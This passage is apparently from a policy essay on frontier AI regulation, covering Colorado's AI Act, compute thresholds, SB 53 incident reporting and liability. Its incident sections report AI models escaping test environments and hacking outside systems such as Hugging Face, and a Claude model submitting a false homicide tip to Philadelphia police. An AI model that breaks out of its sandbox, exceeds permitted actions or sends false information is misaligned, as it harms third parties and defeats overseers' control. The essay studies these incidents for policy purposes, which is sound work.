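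The agency had been right about the hazard and, eventually, about the remedy. Its mistake was to require the remedy on every new truck before trying it on a few hundred. The 1995 rule came 17 years after the ruling, and the first attempt may explain part of that delay. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that defeats in court pushed NHTSA away from writing standards and towards recalling defective vehicles, which was easier to defend. But reliable systems did not exist in 1978, so even a more confident agency would have had to wait for some of that time.

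### Colorado's AI Act

Opponents of early AI rules are most likely to cite Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205. The act covered AI systems used in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or health care, and was not aimed at frontier models. It required businesses to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, or unlawful unequal treatment that results from using an AI system. These steps included running a risk-management programme and assessing each system's likely effects.

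Governor Jared Polis signed the Act despite expressing "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, and legislators instead postponed its effective date from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. The state's attorney general also confirmed he would not enforce the Act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

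Senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. The legislature passed it on May 12, and the governor signed it two days later. The vote was 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The original Act never went into operation, and the new duties begin on January 1, 2027.

The replacement mostly requires disclosure. Developers must give their business customers technical documentation covering a system's intended uses, the categories of data used to train it and its known limitations. Those customers must tell people when they are dealing with such a system. If the system contributes to a refusal or another bad outcome, the customers must explain its role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Until 2030, the attorney general must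 give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation before suing.

Colorado therefore began with required precautions and later replaced them with reporting. The case does not establish that disclosure should come first, because nobody ever had to take the original precautions, so we cannot tell whether they would have reduced discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, gives largely political reasons for the repeal, including general concern about overregulation, the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws, and the European Union's agreement to delay parts of its own AI Act.

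The case is also evidence against the prediction that companies will defend an early rule. Most had not yet spent much on complying, so they had strong reason to oppose it, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. A long gap between passing a law and applying it gives companies time to prepare, but also gives opponents time to organise before anyone has benefited from the law.

After the first law failed, Colorado passed a narrower one, which faces the same pressure. In October 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the state to delay the duties under its new rules until at least twelve months after the final text appears. In its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber objects that the state has not estimated the cost of compliance and that a promise of lenient enforcement is not binding.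 If the state grants the delay, Coloradans will have waited more than three years since the first law for any of the protections.

### Compute thresholds

The compute threshold in frontier AI laws is also a proxy that drifts. Legislators have mostly set it at 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and 25,000 such chips would take about 46 days.

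The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The Commission, up or down |
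| SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer must report on new models and serious incidents; if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework | The legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 22, 2026 | 10^26 | Developer must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, if it also meets revenue and spending tests | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in 2023, explained why thresholds based on training computation are attractive. For a given type of model, more training computation usually means more capability, and computation is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Because the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically exempts small companies. A developer can also work out before training whether the law will apply, which it could not do if the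 law depended on how the finished model performed.

As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of capability. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the amount needed falls by a factor of about six each year. If that rate holds, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The required computation will fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months.

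Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more and more developers over the threshold of 10^26 operations, including some the legislature had not meant to cover. Both problems are real, because rising budgets bring more models above the threshold while better methods allow dangerous models to stay below it.

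Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models should rise as budgets grow. One meant to catch every model that could help a novice make a biological weapon should fall as methods improve, because a model does not become harmless when more capable models appear.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act confuses these two purposes. It requires the Commerce Department to set the threshold to cover only the models that present catastrophic risk, and to account for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, but the text allows the department only to "increase" it. The department must review the number at least every two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability can fall 36-fold between reviews.

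California made its threshold hard to raise or lower. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Instead, the California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. Among other things, it must consider whether a definition is simple, whether outsiders can verify it, and whether developers can tell early on that it applies to them. These are good qualities in a legal trigger, but they also favour keeping a measure like computation after it stops tracking the hazard.

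On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, so a 10^26 threshold now misses models under either purpose. The American definitions count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Anthropic's figure does too, according to a LessWrong post by backslashN (2026) that reports a clarification from an Anthropic researcher, so these models still fall below the threshold.

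The statement does not mean that Anthropic escapes regulation. One model above 10^26 is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California, and a reply to the same LessWrong post points out that Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that. Many of its smaller models could still exceed the EU's threshold. The gap is more serious for a company that trains one very capable model efficiently and never exceeds 10^26.

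Switching to a different number may only start the process again. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

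Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, object more generally to basing regulation on technical properties. Lawmakers choose properties such as computation because they are easy to measure, but a model that writes children's stories and one that screens job applicants can use the same amount of computation and cause very different harms. Wang and Barocas would regulate uses and impacts instead. This works well for hiring or lending, where a business deploys the system and a regulator can inspect it. It works less well for biological weapons, because a person misusing a model to make them would hide that use from regulators.

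The best argument for compute thresholds is that they are a first filter that is easy to apply. Toner and Fist did not expect them to be a complete solution, and predicted that developers would find creative ways to count computation if crossing the threshold brought heavy duties. They compared this to how people split large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000. They suggested combining computation with measures such as test results or the number of users, and letting the regulator update the criteria regularly. The EU has taken a similar approach, in that the Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

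How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what happens to the models that cross it. If developers only have to file a report, including a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, but leaving out a dangerous one means the government may not know it exists. A threshold for disclosure should therefore be low. A threshold for licensing needs to be much more accurate, because mistakes in either direction are serious.

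Drift also undermines the main benefit of starting with disclosure. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. If the most efficient new models fall below the threshold, the state will learn least about the efficiency gains that are making its law obsolete.

SB 53's first year suggests that gaps in an early rule can lead to improvements as well as repeal. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The law did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, the state went further and proposed mandatory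 safety standards in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). These standards are still proposals, and it took a serious incident to produce them.

### Are early rules usually mistaken?

These cases all involve early rules that ran into trouble. Opponents of early regulation often make the broader claim that governments regularly act on false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

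Researchers searched the literature for cases that critics had cited as unnecessary precaution, found 88, and compared each with the scientific evidence. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had responded to a suspected hazard and later evidence showed that the response had been unnecessary. Only four of the 88 qualified.

One was the American swine flu programme of 1976, when the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Another was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress required a warning label in 1977 and dropped it in 2000, after researchers showed that the mechanism in rats did not apply to people. The other two were food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

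Most of the remaining 84 were real risks or cases where scientists were still uncertain. Some had caused alarm but no regulation, so they had not led to an unnecessary rule. Others involved a trade-off between two risks. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is not a good reason to avoid precaution where the evidence warrants it.

The review shows that most of the critics' own examples do not support their case. If false alarms were common, the people looking for them should have found more than four. The share of all early rules that are mistaken could still be higher or lower than 4.5 per cent. Critics had complained about all 88 cases, so false alarms may be more common among them than among early rules in general, but cases in which scientists are still uncertain could also turn out to be false alarms.

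The review also measured only whether the hazard was real. Standard 121 would not count as a false alarm, because trucks did skid and kill people. In the invented example's terms, the review bears on the chance that a hazard is serious, while Utah, the air brakes and compute thresholds are about whether the rule fits. A government can be right about the danger and still require the wrong thing. That worry is more relevant to frontier AI, because many people who accept that the hazards are serious doubt that anyone knows which tests to require.

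### Asbestos

Asbestos is the standard example of the opposite mistake, regulating too late. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930, a government study of 363 asbestos textile workers found lung scarring in about a quarter of them. By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Britain did not ban the last type in use until 1999, and more than 2,000 people a year there were still dying of mesothelioma two decades later.

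David Gee and Morris Greenberg tell the history of asbestos in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). They cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link to mesothelioma was already plausible, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims compared with the 1993 ban. The long delay between exposure and disease made waiting especially harmful. By the time enough people had died to convince everyone, builders had put asbestos into schools, ships and houses.

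Britain introduced asbestos regulations in 1931, requiring manufacturers to control dust in certain factory processes. The rules did not protect most of the people who later cut and fitted the material in shipyards and on building sites, and Britain did not replace them with broader ones until 1969. In the meantime, the narrow rules made it easier to believe that the problem was under control. The asbestos case is therefore a reason to act early, and also to check later whether the rules still cover the hazard.

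The American history suggests that the failure of a late rule can discourage regulators as much as the failure of an early one. In 1989, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because it thought the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options. The EPA did not use the same power to ban another existing chemical until after Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The agency had decades of evidence about asbestos by 1989, so waiting for the science does not by itself protect a rule from being overturned.

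### The trouble with chosen cases

The best-known cases don't show how often early regulation or delay fails, because people know them for having gone badly. Utah and the air brakes can be used to make early regulation look foolish, and asbestos can be used to make delay look deadly.

Selective coverage can make early rules look much worse than they are. Suppose governments pass 200 early rules, 40 bad and 160 good. Scholars and journalists write about 30 of the bad ones, because there was a lawsuit or a repeal, but only 10 of the good ones. Someone who reads everything they write will find that 75 per cent of the rules covered were bad, although only 20 per cent of all the rules were.

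Good early rules attract little attention because the harm they prevent never happens. Thalidomide is an exception because the harm did happen in other countries. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative because the manufacturer had not given her enough evidence that it was safe. Her doubts began with reports of nerve damage, and in 1961 she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Her demands were still keeping it off the market late that year, when doctors linked it to severe limb malformations in babies. Thousands of babies were born with these malformations in countries that had allowed the drug. Without those countries for comparison, Kelsey's decision would have looked like ordinary bureaucratic delay.

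The way cases are selected can also hide one of the four ways to fail, in which companies successfully defend an obsolete rule. None of the cases here shows this. The best examples may be rules that everyone now takes for granted, because a rule defended successfully would probably still be in force and would not appear on a list of repeals.

A fair count of how often early rules fail would include every safety rule that governments adopted within, say, ten years of a technology's arrival, and follow each one regardless of its outcome. It would record separately whether the hazard was real, whether the rule reduced it, and how long any correction took. Colorado's 2024 Act could not be scored on whether it reduced the hazard, since it never took effect. Hansen and Tickner's review comes closest to such a count, but it starts from complaints and mostly concerns chemicals, food and disease.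 It cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for rules about software, let alone frontier models.

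## Disclosure first

A mistaken reporting duty usually does less damage than a mistaken safety requirement, and a reporting duty takes less knowledge to write. The legislature has to work out who is likely to see signs of trouble and what to ask them, but it does not have to know which precaution would help.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most complete trial so far of disclosure-first regulation for frontier models. During its first year, most of what the public learned about AI incidents came from sources other than disclosures under the law.

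### Why evidence might have to come first

Some calls for "evidence-based" AI policy in effect demand strong proof of harm before any regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that such a high standard leads governments to neglect certain risks, and that industries have used it to delay regulation before, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They propose that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. They list 15 goals toward that aim, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had a lot left to do.

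The argument depends on frontier developers controlling the evidence. They decide which dangerous abilities to test for, which results to publish and which logs to keep. If a developer finds no danger because it did not look, officials who need proof before they can act cannot make it look. Casper and colleagues would therefore require much less proof to make companies investigate and report than to restrict what they can build.

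In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required precautions against catastrophes, and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended "trust but verify", in which developers choose their own precautions but outsiders can check the developers' claims about those precautions.

The report covers company disclosures, outside risk assessments, whistleblowers and adverse event reporting, which is similar to how doctors report a drug's side effects after it goes on sale. All four are worth having because a developer knows its own test results but may not see what happens when another company builds a product on its model. Users see harm without knowing the cause, and employees may know about problems that their employer would rather not publish. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, drew on these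 recommendations when he expanded the bill in July 2025, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

### What developers must report, and to whom

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what protections it adds, how it guards its models against theft and who in the company is responsible. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as an autonomous cyberattack.

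Models can also do harm inside the company, before release. Large developers therefore send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to the statutory text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the report need only include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

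SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The protection covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the protection, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). An engineer who notices something alarming in a log while fixing an unrelated fault may not qualify either.

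New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended Act closely follows SB 53 and uses its definition of a critical safety incident, but sets a shorter reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reporting for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category it defines mainly by a lower compute threshold than California's.

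| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
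| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU defines an incident as "serious" if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. Unlike California's definition, the EU's does not require dozens of victims.

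Some of this information would be dangerous to publish, since a description of how a model broke into a server could help the next attacker. California therefore lets companies redact published documents for reasons such as public safety and cybersecurity, and it exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised summary each year. The danger of publication is therefore a weak argument against telling the government. But secrecy also means that another developer with the same fault in its systems may not hear about it until the annual summary, which may not be detailed enough to help.

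### From reports to standards and lawsuits

A report helps regulators write a standard if it identifies a cause that a rule could address. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Claude was taking a cybersecurity test built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. Even without a general theory of how models behave, a regulator could draft a narrow requirement that developers check that a test environment is isolated before they put a model in it.

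Comparing companies is harder, because a company that searches more thoroughly finds more to report, and one that had never looked could have truthfully reported no known incidents. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

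Raw counts can also mislead if companies run different numbers of tests. Suppose one laboratory reports 80 losses of control in 8 million test runs and another reports 10 in 100,000. The first has eight times as many incidents, but at one-tenth the rate. Regulators would need to know how many runs each laboratory made and how it searched them for incidents, but neither is among the four items in a California incident report.

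Safety frameworks have a different weakness. According to an analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for companies' plans. This is still true of the final law, so officials can check whether a company kept its promises but have no official measure of whether those promises were good enough. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little or to promise vaguely. It is much easier to detect a broken promise to delay release whenever a model passes a named test of biological knowledge than a broken promise to use "appropriate safeguards".

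Even clear promises need checking. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Outsiders can supply some of the missing benchmarks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, has a scale for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2. A shared scale like this would let a regulator compare reports from different companies, but it would not determine how many Level 2 incidents are too many.

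Published documents can also serve as evidence in court. Someone suing a developer could use its framework to show which precautions it considered reasonable, and a rival's framework to show that better precautions were feasible. Casper and colleagues want courts to compare developers' documentation in this way, so that companies compete to be thorough. However, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down less. California's incident reports will be less useful to claimants, who cannot obtain them through a public records request, although a court might order the company to hand over its own records.

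### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated exercise in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

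Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the site's records showed the model's false tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police.

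SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report this. The law covers only models above a compute threshold, and Haiku 4.5 is probably below it, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places the model in the company's "small, fast model class". The tip would not have qualified for reporting even if the law had covered the model.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the tip qualify? |
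|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), resulting in death or injury | No. Nobody interfered with the weights. |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. This means harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. |
| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | No. The tip injured nobody, whether or not it counts as a loss of control. |
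| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No. The model misled the police, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content. |

According to the Assembly's 2025 analysis, a late amendment limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. That excludes many near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to report because they reveal a fault before it harms anyone.

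Neither of the other two laws would have helped. The amended RAISE Act uses similar categories and was not yet in force. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came closer because it covered a model acting without a user's request. But it required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The tip did not cause any of the harms on the EU's list.

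A state regulator relying on these reporting duties would therefore have heard about the tip on October 9, when Anthropic described it on its website. The company had already notified the affected agencies and briefed the White House, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

A broader definition of an incident would have made little difference to the timing. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7 or 8. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have expired on October 13. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on October 1, so the police would have heard about a week earlier. The police called the two-month delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable", but nearly all of that delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew what had happened.

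A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't make a company discover incidents sooner. To shorten the first 72 days, a regulator would have to require developers to review their logs within a set time, at least for tests connected to the live internet. That requirement is a small technical standard, so a reporting duty may need some standards from the start.

The content of the report matters as well as its timing. A regulator would have learned little from a short statement that a model had submitted a false tip. Anthropic's account was more useful because it explained that the instructions listed forbidden actions but left out one that mattered. A regulator could then ask other developers whether their instructions have the same gap. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such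 behaviour.

One tip in a spam folder probably does not deserve a state investigation. Anthropic judged that this and the other cases it disclosed had "minimal real-world impact", and an office that received a separate report for every stray web form might miss the serious incidents. A quarterly tally of minor incidents, sorted by cause, would be less work for both sides and would still show whether a problem was becoming more common.

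### What the first year produced

SB 53 has made developers publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but there is still no official count of incidents. The first annual report from the Office of Emergency Services is due January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's registry entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. An incident reported in the law's first week could therefore stay out of public view for almost a year. In Europe, the AI Act does not require the Commission to publish incident reports or a count of them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the Act's incident-reporting duty works.

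Incidents became public in 2026 largely because companies chose to disclose them or someone else noticed. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a security test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in The Verge. The most serious case, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell outside SB 53.

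California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pursued that case by other means. He opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16 he sued OpenAI under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices. According to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told his office they had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to detail all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

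These are allegations that no court has yet tested. It is also hard to tell whether 80 is a lot without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But the figure came from an investigation, not from the reporting system the state had set up to collect such information. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports but has no general power to inspect a laboratory or demand its logs. The EU's law is stronger here, because the Commission can request documents from a developer and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model.

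The federal government also started asking for reports. A State Department spokesman said that one of Anthropic's models had submitted visa applications during a test. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the first action by President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By mid-October the task force was telling laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

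Disclosure did not become a substitute for action in California, although that is a common worry about it. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The mandatory standards he proposed in November would come with independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

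This is some evidence that disclosure can lead to standards, but only weak evidence that SB 53's own reports did. The governor's office cited dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, but most of those known to the public had come out through company blog posts, journalists and victims. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law as a critical first step but recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will need people who can understand what developers send it.

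### How earlier reporting schemes failed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried voluntary disclosure for nanomaterials, which are substances with particles or structures so small that they can behave differently from the same chemical in bulk. Companies were already selling nanomaterials, but the EPA knew little about how toxic they were or how many workers breathed them in. In January 2008 the agency launched the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program and invited companies to send in what they knew. Companies could also help produce new test data through a second part of the programme.

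In its interim report, the agency said that 29 companies and trade associations had submitted information on 123 materials by December 2008. It estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. Several submissions lacked the hazard or exposure data that the agency most needed, and only four companies agreed to take part in the testing.

The EPA ended the programme in 2009 but did not issue a compulsory reporting rule until January 2017, and that rule was only a one-time request for existing information. In the meantime, the agency restricted some new nanomaterials individually. Still, nine years passed between the first request for information and an enforceable one, which is a better example of disclosure delaying action than anything in California so far.

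A flaw in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 would have made it hard for the EPA to force companies to test their materials. Before ordering tests on a chemical, the agency had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which it often needed test results to show, or that companies produced it in large amounts and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The agency also had to complete a full rulemaking, which could take years.

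In 2005, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Manufacturers had to notify the agency before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data. A company that tested voluntarily had to report any substantial risk it found, which often gave companies a reason not to test. When Congress rewrote the chemical safety law in 2016, it let the EPA order testing without first finding a risk.

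The chemicals case supports Casper and colleagues' argument that a regulator should not have to prove danger before it can ask about it. SB 53 requires no such proof for routine reports, which a developer must file even if nobody suspects its model is dangerous. The problem could return if a legislature allowed follow-up questions only after a catastrophe or strong evidence of one.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that compulsory disclosure can fail too. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year. They must also post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tools.

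Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these postings. They found 18 audits, which is fewer than 5 per cent of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has wrongly decided the law does not apply.

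An employer with a bad audit also has a reason to withhold it, because rejected applicants could use the figures in a discrimination claim. The fine for a first violation is at most $500. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city had relied largely on complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

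Government bodies can misjudge their own systems as well. California requires state agencies to report the high-risk automated systems they use to make decisions about people. According to *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026), agencies reported none one year and six the next, including some they should have reported earlier. Under SB 53, frontier developers similarly judge whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and the state may never learn about events they decide not to report.

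Reporting works better when the trigger is a plain fact. The owner or operator of an American chemical plant must notify the federal Chemical Safety Board within eight hours of an accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. The board received 46 reports in one three-month period, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*. Congress told the board to set up such a system in 1990, but the board issued the rule only in 2020, after a court ordered it to.

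A similar trigger for frontier developers could be a model gaining access to an outside computer system without permission, or sending false information to a real organisation during a test. Neither condition would require anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The Philadelphia tip would have met the second condition, and the visa applications probably would have too.

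## Liability first

A company can obey every disclosure rule and still keep doing something dangerous. Liability gives it a financial reason to stop. Ordinary accident law already applies to AI developers, so a legislature that put liability first would strengthen that law and let companies choose their own precautions.

Starting with liability works best when the victim can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it. It works much less well for the catastrophes that most frontier AI laws aim to prevent.

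### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

A negligence rule makes a company pay for harm only if it was careless, while strict liability makes it pay for any harm it causes. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. A demolition crew whose blasting cracks a neighbour's wall, for example, must pay for the damage even if it did everything right.

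Product liability makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. A product can be defective because it left the factory with a fault, because its design makes every unit dangerous, or because the manufacturer failed to warn users. When judging a design, courts usually ask whether a safer one was feasible, which is much like asking whether the manufacturer was careful enough, even though product liability is often called strict liability.

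In a strict liability case, the court has to determine what harm occurred and who caused it. In a negligence case, it must also decide how much care was enough, and it can require more than normal industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which could have picked up storm warnings. Most tugs had none, but the owner still lost, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could likewise find that every frontier developer was skipping a worthwhile safety test, but somebody would have to prove that the test was worthwhile, which is harder than proving the value of a storm warning.

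Also, under a negligence rule, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the rule gives it no reason to release fewer models or deploy them less widely. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents.

### What the company stands to lose

Shavell's four factors for choosing between liability and regulation are knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative costs.

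Developers' knowledge of their own models is a reason to rely on liability, but liability can only make a company act on the risk it perceives. In an extension of Shavell's companion model, companies that underestimate a danger take too little care, and a regulator with better information can correct the mistake. A frontier AI developer may know its model best, while a government may know more about other parts of the risk, such as how terrorists acquire weapons.

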